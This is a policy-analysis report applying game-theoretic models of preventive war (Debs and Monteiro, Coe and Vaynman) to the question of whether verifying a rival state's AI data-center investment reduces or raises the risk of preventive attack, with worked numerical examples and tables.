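# Whether Verifying AI Investment Stabilizes Rivalry or Invites Preventive Attack

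## The rivalry, the monitoring and the basic terms

Computing hardware is the easiest part of a country's artificial intelligence (AI) effort for outsiders to watch. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialized chips, housed in large data centers that use a great deal of electricity. A state that fears a rival's progress in AI can follow the rival's data center construction by satellite, or through declarations and inspections if the rival agrees to them. Theories of war and nuclear proliferation give reasons to expect that such knowledge keeps the peace, because a state that knows what its rival is building need not act on suspicion. They also give reasons to expect that it encourages attack, because a state can use it to decide when and where to strike.

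In this report, the *builder* is the state that invests in AI, and the *monitor* is the rival state that watches it and might act against it. In an imaginary example, the monitor's analysts find a large new construction site in satellite images. They report that the builder is putting up an AI data center that will draw one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor, and open in eighteen months. If the monitor's leaders had feared a site three times as large, ready by spring, they are calmer after reading the report, because the builder is slower than they thought and they have time to respond in ways other than an attack.

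Leaders who believe that one gigawatt is enough for a decisive lead in AI would read the same report differently. They would learn that the site matters, that it is unfinished, and that it stands in one known place within reach of missiles or saboteurs. In eighteen months, the chance to stop it may be gone. The difference comes from what these leaders already feared and what they think a finished site would do.

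Writers disagree about whether any data center could be decisive. Some think that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists specific fears, including that such a system could find an adversary's nuclear submarines or make missile defense leak-proof. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would be so decisive. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no way to test them together beforehand. But leaders act on what they believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr warns that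 either the United States or China may come to think that the other is on the verge of superintelligence, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

### Preventive action and the problems behind it

A *preemptive* attack hits an enemy that seems about to attack, while a *preventive* attack comes earlier, when no attack is imminent but the attacker fears what its rival will later be able to do. Bombing a half-built data center or sabotaging its software would be preventive. *Preventive action* covers sabotage and limited strikes as well as war. People often confuse the two words. In September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote of a "preemptive strike" in *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which condemned an American report that discusses hitting Chinese data centers to keep China from getting advanced AI first.

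In the study of war, the standard explanation for why a state would fight over a danger that has not arrived is the *commitment problem*: a state cannot bind itself to a promise it will later have reason to break. A made-up example shows how this can lead to war between two states that would both prefer a bargain.

The builder and the monitor share an endless stream of benefits worth 10 today, of which 1 comes from the current year and 9 from all later years. A benefit that arrives a year later counts for a tenth less, and next year the stream will again be worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The monitor would currently win with a probability of 70 percent, so war now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to it. In a year, the builder's new capabilities will have reversed the odds. The builder could then get 6 by fighting and will accept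 no less in a settlement, which leaves the monitor 4, or 3.6 in today's terms. Even if the builder hands over all of this year's benefits, the monitor gets only 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, less than the 6 it expects from attacking now.

The builder would promise to ask for less next year, since it would get only 2 from a war now. But nothing will bind it to that promise next year. If power shifted only to even odds, this would not lead to war. The builder could insist on only 4 and the monitor could get up to 6.4 by waiting, which both would accept. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) restates the general condition, which comes from the political scientist Robert Powell. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, that surplus is 2, while the shift is worth 3.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

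Better monitoring does nothing by itself to solve this problem. In the example, the monitor attacks because it knows exactly what is coming. The hopeful case for monitoring depends on what causes the shift in power. Some shifts are *exogenous*, as when one country's economy grows faster than another's. An *endogenous power shift* results from a state's own decision to invest, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts are of this sort. A state can decide not to invest if it expects the investment to bring an attack. In the example, the builder would then stay at its present strength, and the monitor would have no reason to fight.

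The *compute buildout*, the acquisition of AI chips, data centers and the power to run them, looks endogenous because someone must choose to buy the chips. But the term fits imperfectly, since private companies make many of these decisions for commercial reasons, and a government that stopped them would give up economic growth along with whatever military advantage its rival feared.

This kind of deterrence also works only if the monitor can tell whether the builder is investing. If it cannot, there is an *information problem*, meaning that one side cannot observe something that matters to its decision. The builder may then invest in secret and present the finished result. The monitor, knowing that the builder is tempted to do this, may attack on suspicion when the builder was not investing, which is a *mistaken preventive war*.

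The information problem already exists in a mild form with AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks whether China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. It considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the policy is a messy mix of all four. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American leader who counted Chinese data centers would still not know which of them, if any, were part of such a race.

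### What monitoring can reveal

AI systems also depend on data and on algorithms, the procedures by which a system learns. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why would-be monitors still focus on computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted and that come from a very concentrated supply chain.

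*Unilateral monitoring* means watching a rival without its help, through satellites, intercepted communications, spies or public records. *Cooperative monitoring* needs the consent of the builder, which declares its chips, admits inspectors, or accepts devices that check what its hardware does. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, for instance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could block a large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, until several states approved it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a draft treaty, concludes that until remote methods mature, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off.

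Whatever the method, a monitor can learn four different things.

One thing to verify is whether an investment exists and how large it is. A big data center is hard to hide, and its power supply indicates roughly how many chips it can hold. The total number of chips across all sites is harder to estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training job over several sites, among the factors that determine which chips a monitoring regime should cover.

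The purpose of the investment is a separate matter. The same chips can train a new model, run existing models for customers, or do work unrelated to AI. A photograph of a data center's roof cannot show which of these the chips are doing, so finding out how they are used generally requires either the builder's help or a spy.

Progress is how far the program has come and how soon it will produce results. Information about progress is *early warning*. It may be the hardest kind to obtain because AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor observable.

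Finally, monitoring can reveal *targeting knowledge*, meaning where the program is and how to damage it. This includes the site's location and layout, the substation that powers it, the weak point in its network, and perhaps the few engineers it could not do without.

Knowledge of size and use mostly serves reassurance. The monitor can learn whether the investment it fears exists, and an innocent builder can prove its innocence. Early warning and targeting knowledge can serve an attack by showing how long the monitor has and what it should hit. This division is rough, because early warning reassures when the program is years behind, and an accurate count of chips can alarm.

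The main dispute is over whether a monitor can gain reassuring knowledge without also gaining dangerous knowledge. The two often come together. A satellite image that proves a data center exists also gives its coordinates. An inspector who enters the building to verify what the chips are doing also learns where the cooling plant is. A data center's size also indicates something about progress, because AI systems have tended to perform predictably better as more computing power goes into them. Sastry and colleagues suggest using public figures on hardware to estimate what a developer's systems can do now and later. They also list the leakage of sensitive strategic information among the risks of governing AI through its hardware.

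Some methods reveal less. A registry, for example, could record how many chips a country has bought without listing which building holds them, though someone would still have to check that the registry was accurate. The draft treaty of 2025 similarly allows less invasive monitoring at sensitive sites, on the grounds that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers at all. This makes the treaty easier to sign but weakens the checks at the sites a rival would worry about most. Political scientists use the term *transparency-security trade-off* for this conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that a country becomes easier to attack.

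### The two theses

Both positions concern what happens as the *detection probability* rises. That probability is the chance that the monitor receives unambiguous evidence of an investment the builder is actually making.

The *reassurance thesis* holds that a higher probability of detection makes preventive action less likely, provided that a dangerous power shift can come only from the builder's own decision to invest and that the monitor can credibly threaten to stop that investment by force. The builder expects discovery and holds back, and the monitor has no need to act on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro derive this result from a formal model for the limiting case of perfect transparency, in which peace prevails. The claim that each partial gain in transparency also helps is stronger and needs its own argument.

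The *exposure thesis* is that better monitoring can make preventive action more likely when the means of detection also supply targeting knowledge or early warning, and that this effect can outweigh the reassurance monitoring provides. Targeting knowledge makes an attack easier or more effective, and early warning can remove a doubt that had kept the monitor from attacking.

Several sources support the second route, although none tests monitoring directly. Rendall and colleagues think that the superpowers would be especially likely to risk war if it were evident that a rival's leading AIs were undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors at a growing pace. They suggest that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which may lower the risk. *Peaceful Uncertainty* concerns war more generally. Most formal models of the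 commitment problem assume that states foresee power shifts, and these standard models predict too much war when states must instead estimate the shifts from past and present capabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could promise not to abuse a decisive lead in AI. The promise is hard to make credible to adversaries who are very confident that the lead is coming, and easier if they are unsure.

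According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of an analysis of preventive action, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is.

The two theses do not flatly contradict each other. The reassurance thesis assumes that monitoring changes only what the monitor knows about the investment, while the exposure thesis allows it to also change how well the monitor would fare if it attacked. Which effect is larger has to be determined for each satellite program or inspection regime, and the answer could differ between a chip registry and a team of resident inspectors. The reassurance thesis also depends on the builder believing the threat of attack. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine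 the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, though they say either might risk war to avoid a decisive disadvantage.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

The CNAS report, published on August 27, 2026, shows how close the two uses of monitoring now are in American policy debate. In the same list, it recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, also wants Washington to begin assessing what intelligence would be needed to justify increasingly aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

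The same list calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, and in May the two governments' leaders had already told their representatives to set one up. If American negotiators use such a channel to ask for better data on Chinese computing power, their counterparts will have to guess whether the data would go to those who track AGI or those who plan the intervention.

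## Why perfect knowledge of a rival's investment should prevent war

The reassurance thesis rests largely on a formal model that Debs and Monteiro published in *International Organization* in 2014. In the model, the shift in power is endogenous, because it results from one state's investment, which takes effect only after a delay and which the other state may not notice. Debs and Monteiro had nuclear weapons in mind, but the mathematics is not specific to those weapons, so the investment could equally be in AI chips.

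### The model step by step

Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. In the first period, events follow this order:

1. The builder decides whether to invest, at a cost *k*. The investment makes it stronger only in the second period.
2. The monitor looks for evidence. If the builder has invested, the monitor sees unambiguous proof with probability *p*, the detection probability. If the builder has not invested, the monitor sees nothing.
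3. The monitor either attacks, which keeps the investment from paying off, or offers the builder a share of the benefit.
4. The builder accepts the offer or fights.

In the second period the monitor makes a new offer, this time to a builder that may have become stronger.

The delay between the investment and its payoff is essential because it gives the monitor time to act. It also matters that proof never appears by mistake, because a monitor that sees proof then knows that the builder has invested. A monitor that sees none can't tell whether the builder hasn't invested or has hidden its work.

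Two more quantities determine the outcome. *E* is the amount by which a successful investment would raise what the builder could get from a war in the second period, discounted because it comes later. The monitor has to offer the builder as much as the builder could get by fighting, so *E* is also what the monitor loses if it lets the investment succeed. *C* is the part of the benefit that a preventive war in the first period would waste. In this model the monitor bears all of *C*, because in peacetime it offers the builder only what the builder could get from war and keeps the rest.

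In two cases, peace holds regardless of what the monitor can see. If *E* is smaller than *k*, the investment costs more than it brings in, so the builder does not make it. If *E* is smaller than *C*, an attack would harm the monitor more than the power shift would, so the monitor tolerates the shift, and a builder that finds the investment worthwhile makes it and becomes stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, put North Korea in this second category because its conventional forces could do so much damage to the United States and its allies that a preventive war would have been worse than a North Korean bomb.

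The dangerous cases arise when *E* exceeds both *k* and *C*, so that the builder wants to invest and the monitor would rather fight than allow it. If the monitor sees everything (*p* = 1), it attacks whenever the builder invests, and the builder has spent *k* for nothing. The builder foresees this and does not invest, and the monitor, seeing no investment, has no reason to attack. This holds however large *E* is.

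The builder still cannot bind itself to a promise not to invest. But when detection is perfect, the threat of attack deters it from investing, so it does not need a binding promise. The political scientist David Lake, in his reply to Debs and Monteiro, described this as converting a commitment problem into an information problem.

Suppose the monitor detects investment with probability *p* and attacks only on proof. The builder then escapes detection with probability 1 − *p*, so investing is worth (1 − *p*)*E*. If that is no more than *k*, the builder does not invest and there is no war. Peace therefore requires a detection probability of at least 1 − *k*/*E*, rather than perfect transparency.

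Below that threshold, neither side can settle on one predictable action. If the monitor always stayed peaceful when it saw nothing, the builder would invest. If the builder always invested, the monitor would attack even without proof. But if the monitor always attacked, the builder would gain nothing by investing, and the monitor would have no reason to attack a builder that had not invested. Debs and Monteiro show that in the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing, both sides act unpredictably.

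The builder invests with probability

*q* = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*E*/*C*).

At this rate, a monitor that has seen nothing is suspicious enough to be indifferent between attacking and making an offer. The monitor always attacks when it has proof. When it has none, it stays peaceful with probability

*r* = *k* / ((1 − *p*)*E*),

which makes the builder indifferent between investing and holding back. Nobody has to imagine presidents rolling dice. The probabilities can also stand for what each government is unable to predict about the other.

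### A worked example

To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, suppose the power shift is worth 0.5, a preventive war costs 0.3 and the investment costs 0.1. The threshold is then 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8.

With a detection probability of 0.5, the formulas give *q* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.4. In 200 such rivalries, 150 builders invest, and the monitors get proof against 75 of them and attack. The monitors see nothing in the other 125 rivalries, where 75 builders are hiding an investment and 50 are innocent. They attack 60 percent of this group, which means 45 hidden investors and 30 innocent states. In total, 30 of the 150 wars, or 20 percent, are mistaken.

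With these numbers, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If the monitor has seen nothing, there is a 60 percent chance that the builder is hiding an investment. The monitor's expected loss from staying peaceful is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the cost of war. A builder that invests escapes detection half the time, and the monitor then stays peaceful 40 percent of the time. The builder's expected gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the cost of the investment.

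| Detection probability | Builder invests | Monitor stays peaceful if it sees nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 40% | 75% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 67% | 72% | 8% |
| just below 0.8 | 88% | almost 100% | 71% | almost none |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | no wars |

According to the first corollary in Debs and Monteiro, better detection narrows the conditions under which war can happen. Where war can still happen, better detection makes it less likely and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken. The model therefore supports the stronger form of the reassurance thesis, that every gain in transparency helps.

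But in this example, going from total ignorance to a 70 percent chance of detection lowers the chance of war by only eight percentage points. Raising the chance of detection to 80 percent removes the remaining danger.

Partial transparency does protect states that are not investing. With no detection, 32 of every 100 rivalries end in an attack on such a state, but just below the threshold almost none do. Over the same range, wars against states that are investing rise from 48 to 71 in 100, because in equilibrium builders invest more often as detection improves. The better the monitor's detection, the more reassuring it is to see nothing. A completely reassured monitor would leave hidden investors alone, so more builders would invest until seeing nothing was suspicious again. It is hard to know whether real governments behave like this, and it may be the model's least believable prediction.

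The shape of the curve depends on the values assumed. If a preventive war cost only 0.05, the chance of war would still start at 80 percent but would fall to 29 percent just below the threshold, so partial transparency would reduce the risk much more.

The sudden drop at 0.8 also comes partly from the assumption that both sides know all the costs exactly. If the monitor instead knows only that *k* is between 0.05 and 0.15, with every value equally likely, the chance of war falls from about 62 percent at a detection probability of 0.73 to 40 percent at 0.8 and zero at 0.9. A government funding monitoring would then have no single threshold to aim for, but it could still expect the last improvements in detection to matter more than the early ones.

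### A peace that rests on a threat

The builder in this model stays weak because the monitor would attack it otherwise. If the monitor loses the ability or the will to attack, so that *C* rises above *E*, the buildout will go ahead even if it is fully visible. This is a serious limitation for two nuclear powers, since Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would go to war over something that appears harmless.

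The builder also gets nothing in return for its restraint. Both below and above the threshold, it can expect exactly what it would get by never investing and accepting the monitor's minimum offers. The monitor captures the entire gain from avoiding war, 0.3 in the example. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge this in the longer version of their model, in which peace through deterrence comes on the terms most favorable to the monitor. So a builder in this model has no reason to pay for inspections or accept any inconvenience from them, even though they would prevent a war.

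The threat is weak for the same reason. The monitor's peacetime offers are no better for the builder than war, so the builder loses only the money it invested if the monitor attacks. If building is cheap compared with the power it brings, the threat deters building only when detection is nearly certain. Lowering *k* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the detection threshold in the example from 0.8 to 0.98.

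### False alarms

In the model, an innocent builder never sets off a false alarm. Satellite analysts watching data centers cannot rule out false alarms, because the same building can hold a crash program or an ordinary cloud business.

Even a small rate of false alarms rules out complete peace in the two-period game. If builders never invested, the monitor would know that every alarm was false and would ignore it. But a builder could then invest safely. The threat of attack is credible only if some alarms are real, so builders must sometimes invest and monitors must sometimes attack.

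The damage from false alarms can be modest. If the costs are the same as in the example, detection works 90 percent of the time, and 5 percent of innocent builders set off an alarm, then builders invest about 8 percent of the time and monitors attack after about 89 percent of alarms. The chance of war is about 10 percent, compared with zero without false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the chance falls to about 2 percent. In both cases, 40 percent of the wars are attacks on builders that had not invested.

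With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, raising the probability of detecting a real investment from 0.9 to 1 reduces the chance of war only from about 10 percent to about 9 percent. A monitor that already detects most large sites would therefore do better to find out what the sites are for.

Another model supports the view that accurate intelligence makes the monitoring state more cautious. In *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (2017), Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser study a state that may be building a bomb and can refuse full inspection, and a rival that relies on imperfect intelligence. The rival is more cautious when its intelligence is highly accurate and aggressive when it is less accurate. But their equilibrium includes an outcome they call tragic, in which the first state refuses inspection and the rival attacks, even though there is no bomb and the rival's intelligence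 correctly indicates this.

This can happen because the rival does not know that its intelligence is correct, even when it is, and the refusal leaves it with no other evidence. A later article, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), adds that a state without a bomb might even want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad, in which case the threat of attack would not deter it.

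### When the investment also makes money

Debs and Monteiro assume that the investment has no value apart from the power it brings. That fits a bomb program, which yields nothing until it produces a bomb. AI data centers also sell services to paying customers, which changes the builder's calculation.

Let *b* be the commercial return on the investment, and suppose for now that an attack would destroy it along with the military gain. A builder that escapes detection now gets *E* + *b* instead of *E*, so the gamble is worth (1 − *p*)(*E* + *b*). The threshold rises to 1 − *k*/(*E* + *b*). With *b* = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, that is 0.875 instead of 0.8. With *b* = 0.9, it is about 0.93. Peace therefore requires a higher probability of detection when the investment has commercial value, but a sufficiently reliable monitor can still secure it.

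The result is much worse if the commercial return survives the attack, because perfect transparency can then make conflict certain. Suppose the monitor sabotages the training run it fears, and the data center goes back to serving customers a few weeks later. If those customers bring in more than the builder spent, the builder will invest even if it is certain to be caught. In the example, it would spend 0.1 and earn 0.3 no matter what the monitor did. A monitor that sees everything and finds the power shift intolerable will therefore attack every time.

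In practice, only some of the return would survive, and the result depends on whether that part covers the builder's costs. This suggests that limited sabotage, which looks like the safer option for the monitor, might deter less than its planners expect, because the builder could still make a profit.

Commercial ties can also favor peace. If the monitor's own companies depend on the builder's data centers, an attack costs the monitor more, and *C* may rise above *E*. The monitor would then accept the power shift, though this differs from the peace the reassurance thesis predicts, because the builder does not hold back.

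Commercial use also makes detection harder to define. In the model, *p* refers to evidence of the feared investment, so finding 95 percent of a rival's large data centers does not establish that *p* is 0.95.

### Paying the builder to hold back

The political scientist William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, argued on the same blog that the model left out an obvious alternative to war. A builder wants to become stronger so that it can get a better deal, so the monitor could offer it nearly the same deal now. The builder would then gain nothing by investing, and its promise not to invest would be credible even if the monitor could see nothing. The monitor could also keep part of the money that the builder saved. According to Spaniel, this fails only when the necessary concession is so large that the monitor would rather fight.

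The two-period game rules out such a bargain, because the builder has already made its choice when the first offer arrives and the monitor has no reason to be generous in the last period. Debs and Monteiro allow for it in a version that repeats indefinitely, where the monitor can keep paying as long as nobody breaks the deal. They find that payments can secure peace in some cases where threats alone cannot. But payments also make war more tempting to the monitor, because war would disarm the builder for a while without them.

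Another invented example shows how payments and detection work together. The game repeats every year, and a benefit counts for 10 percent less if it comes a year later. The builder must give up half of one year's total benefit to invest, which would raise its yearly war payoff by 0.3. A war wastes 0.3 and keeps the builder from trying again for five years. Threats alone keep the peace if the detection probability is at least 0.81, and adding payments lowers that threshold to 0.61. At a detection probability of 0.7, the builder wants about 3 percent of the total benefit each year in return for not investing, and the monitor is willing to give up almost 6 percent. At 0.5, the builder wants about 9 percent, and the two sides reach no deal.

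Better detection reduces the concessions needed to satisfy the builder, a benefit of monitoring that the two-period game does not capture. A monitor with mediocre intelligence should therefore consider concessions before more satellites. More patience on both sides does not guarantee a deal, however, because a patient builder cares more about the years in which it would be strong and may demand more than the monitor will concede.

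Spaniel also points out that inspections, besides providing information, make cheating more expensive, because they rule out the best places to build secretly, which are usually the cheapest. In the first example, doubling the cost of investment from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. A registry of AI chips might have the same effect if it forced a secret program to rely on smuggled hardware spread over many small sites, even if no one was ever caught.

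The reply printed below Spaniel's post supports work on the cost of building but defends the role of information. Spaniel accepts that the threat of war would deter the builder if the monitor had perfect information, so war requires something to be hidden in his account too. The reply adds that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programs, it might still have attacked because it doubted that it would detect a future attempt.

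That is a demanding standard for any monitoring arrangement. Peace in the model depends on the monitor expecting to catch the builder in future years as well, and a single inspection that finds nothing covers only the present. For AI, a one-time declaration of all existing chips would do little to meet this standard unless the monitor could also track new purchases.

### What the monitor believes

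Lake's main objection to Debs and Monteiro was that leaders do not weigh evidence as the model assumes. He argued that practically everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. If so, the administration acted as if it had full information, but the information was wrong. Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials were unsure whether Iraq had a program and feared that they would miss a future one.

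The historical disagreement matters for the theory because the two accounts imply different remedies. Better evidence can calm leaders who are unsure, but leaders who have already made up their minds may explain it away. A higher probability of detection would not then protect an innocent state from them.

Debs and Monteiro also argued that the war did not require misperceptions, since their model can produce it without them. This shows that rational leaders could have fought, but not that the actual leaders were rational. Lake made the same objection, that a rational model can predict a war and still not be the right explanation for it.

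He also thought that the administration had badly underestimated *C*, the cost of the war, because it left out the cost of governing Iraq afterward. In the first example, suppose that an attack would cost 0.6, more than the power shift of 0.5 that it would prevent. A well-informed monitor would never attack, but if its leaders believe that the cost is 0.3, they will behave exactly as in the table. Observing the builder's data centers more closely would not correct this mistake, because it concerns what happens after the attack.

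## What changes when monitoring also shows where to strike

So far, better monitoring has changed only the detection probability, *p*, while the cost of a preventive war, *C*, has stayed fixed. But monitoring often also reveals where to strike, which can lower *C*.

Debs and Monteiro distinguish uncertainty about whether a state is investing from uncertainty about where and how it is doing so. Their model represents the first as *p* and includes the second in the cost of war, since an attacker that doesn't know exactly what to hit needs a larger and more wasteful attack. In their view, either kind of uncertainty can change while the other stays fixed.

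This is right as a point of logic. A defector may reveal that a secret program exists without knowing where it is, and a monitor can know every data center's address without knowing what the chips inside are for. But that doesn't establish how often the two kinds of knowledge occur together in practice.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a builder that decides whether to open itself to monitoring. Opening up makes the monitor more likely to detect an investment, but it may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war, worsen the builder's and reduce the total destruction. Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or collect targets for limited strikes. The paper gives the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.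 With easy access to those bases, the United States might have learned whether Iran was complying, and also what to bomb in a future conflict.

Debs and Monteiro showed that war over an investment requires some chance of hiding it. Coe and Vaynman ask why the builder doesn't let the monitor look. They answer that there is a second commitment problem: the monitor cannot promise not to exploit what it sees. Some level of monitoring would always support a deal if the monitor could make that promise, but without it, the transparency-security trade-off may leave no level that both sides can accept.

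*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could reveal where a country's computing bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work, both of which an attacker would find useful.

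*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers the link from the attacker's side. It proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Its list of tactics starts with espionage, which a state uses to find targets, and then moves to tampering with training data or chip factories. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines the same trade-off in small satellites and AI tools for analyzing intelligence, and concludes that they do not always make arms control easier.

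### Cheaper attacks and longer setbacks

In the model, knowing where to strike can lower *C*, the total value a war wastes across both sides, or improve the monitor's odds of winning. *C* falls if the monitor can cut the power to one building instead of bombing a whole industrial district. It doesn't fall if only the odds change, because the builder then loses what the monitor gains.

Even so, improving the monitor's odds in a war can make peace harder to keep. A builder that expects to do worse in a war has more to gain from an investment that would make it safe. If that raised the value of the power shift, *E*, from 0.5 to 0.6, while building still cost 0.1, the detection probability needed for peace would rise from 0.8 to 0.83.

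An attacker that knows which equipment takes years to replace can also do longer-lasting damage. Debs and Monteiro study lasting damage in the indefinitely repeated version of their game, where a preventive war prevents the builder from investing for *N* periods afterward. They call *N* the effectiveness of the war. Their second corollary is that as effectiveness rises, war becomes possible in more cases, less likely within those cases, and more often mistaken.

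The derivation in Debs and Monteiro's appendix shows why a longer setback works like a cheaper attack. The monitor compares what it would lose each year to a stronger builder with the cost of war spread over the years that the war buys. If next year's benefit counts for *δ* times as much as this year's, that yearly cost is

*C*(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δ*^(*N*+1)).

In the repeated example from the previous section, the investment would raise the builder's yearly war payoff by 0.3, war wastes 0.3, and *δ* is 0.9. The monitor's yearly loss from a successful investment is 0.27 after discounting for the delay. Suppose the detection probability is 0.5.

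If the builder can try again the next year, the attack costs 0.30 per year gained. This is more than 0.27, so the monitor does not attack and the buildout goes ahead. If the attack also stops the builder from trying the following year, the cost per year gained drops to about 0.16 and war becomes possible. In any year when the builder could invest, the chance of war is 67 percent, and 73 percent of the wars are mistaken. If the attack stops the builder for five further years, the cost per year gained is about 0.06. The chance of war is slightly lower, at 64 percent, but 93 percent of the wars are mistaken.

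These shares are extreme because the builder in this example rarely invests. The direction of the change is easiest to explain in the two-period game, where a monitor that has seen nothing is willing to attack once the chance that the builder is hiding something reaches *C*/*E*. With *E* at 0.5, lowering the cost of attacking, *C*, from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers that threshold from 60 to 40 percent. A lower cost therefore deters some builders from investing, but it also leads the monitor to act on weaker suspicion against builders that have not invested.

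### Two worked cases

The two cases below and the table after them are this report's own calculations. They use Debs and Monteiro's two-period formulas but drop the assumption that detection leaves the cost of war unchanged. In both cases, the power shift is worth 0.5 and the investment costs 0.1.

In the first case, the monitor starts without any monitoring, and a preventive war would cause losses of 0.6, more than the power shift it would prevent. No threat to attack is therefore credible. The builder invests and becomes stronger, and nobody fights.

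The monitor then acquires satellites and informants that give it a 50 percent chance of detecting the investment. The monitor also learns from them what to hit, which cuts the cost of an attack to 0.3. The threat of attack is now credible, but detection is too unreliable to deter the builder, so the chance of war rises from zero to 75 percent. If the same monitoring had raised the chance of detection to at least 80 percent, the builder would not have invested and the chance of war would have stayed at zero.

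The second case starts in a rivalry that is already dangerous. As in the previous section's example, detection is at 0.5 and an attack costs 0.3, so the chance of war is 75 percent and 20 percent of wars are mistaken. New information about the builder's sites cuts the cost of an attack to 0.2 but does not improve detection. The chance of war falls to 71 percent, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises to 36 percent.

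In 200 such rivalries, that means 143 wars instead of 150. The number of builders that invest falls from 150 to about 114, because the threat deters some of them. But attacks on innocent builders rise from 30 to about 51, an increase that a count of wars alone would miss.

In both cases, the cost of war changes in a single step. In practice, detection and targeting are likely to improve together as a monitoring program grows. The next table shows what happens if each 0.1 increase in the detection probability lowers the cost of war by 0.06.

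| Detection probability | Cost of war | Builder invests | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | no wars |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 100% | 0% | no wars |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 97% | 80% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 65% | 64% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0% | 0% | no wars |

War becomes possible when the detection probability passes about 0.17, where the cost of an attack drops below 0.5, and stops being possible at 0.8. Between those values, monitoring is good enough to guide an attack but not to reassure. Real rivalries would not have such sharp thresholds, since neither side knows the other's costs exactly. But the middle of the range would still be worse than either end, and a monitoring program that starts from nothing has to pass through it.

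The order in which the knowledge arrives therefore matters. If detection had reached 0.8 while an attack still cost more than 0.5, the monitor would have seen the buildout but been unable to stop it. If the cost had then fallen, the threat would have become credible when the builder could no longer hide, so the dangerous range would never have appeared. This also complicates the exposure thesis. While the cost stayed above 0.5, better detection alone would never have stopped the buildout, because the builder would have had nothing to fear from being seen.

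The width of the range depends on what leaders think is at stake. If they valued the power shift at 0.8 instead of 0.5, an attack would be credible even with no monitoring, and securing peace would require a detection probability of about 0.88. Daley similarly argues, without the mathematics, that whether disclosure reassures or destabilizes can depend on how decisive states expect the AI race to be.

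*Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a dissertation, finds statistical evidence that large expected shifts in power provoke war less when there is more uncertainty about them. But this uncertainty is about the shift itself, whereas the monitor in the first case holds back because it does not know what to hit. The finding makes it more plausible that better information can be dangerous, but it does not test whether learning where to strike makes an attack more likely.

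### Why the monitor may want it anyway

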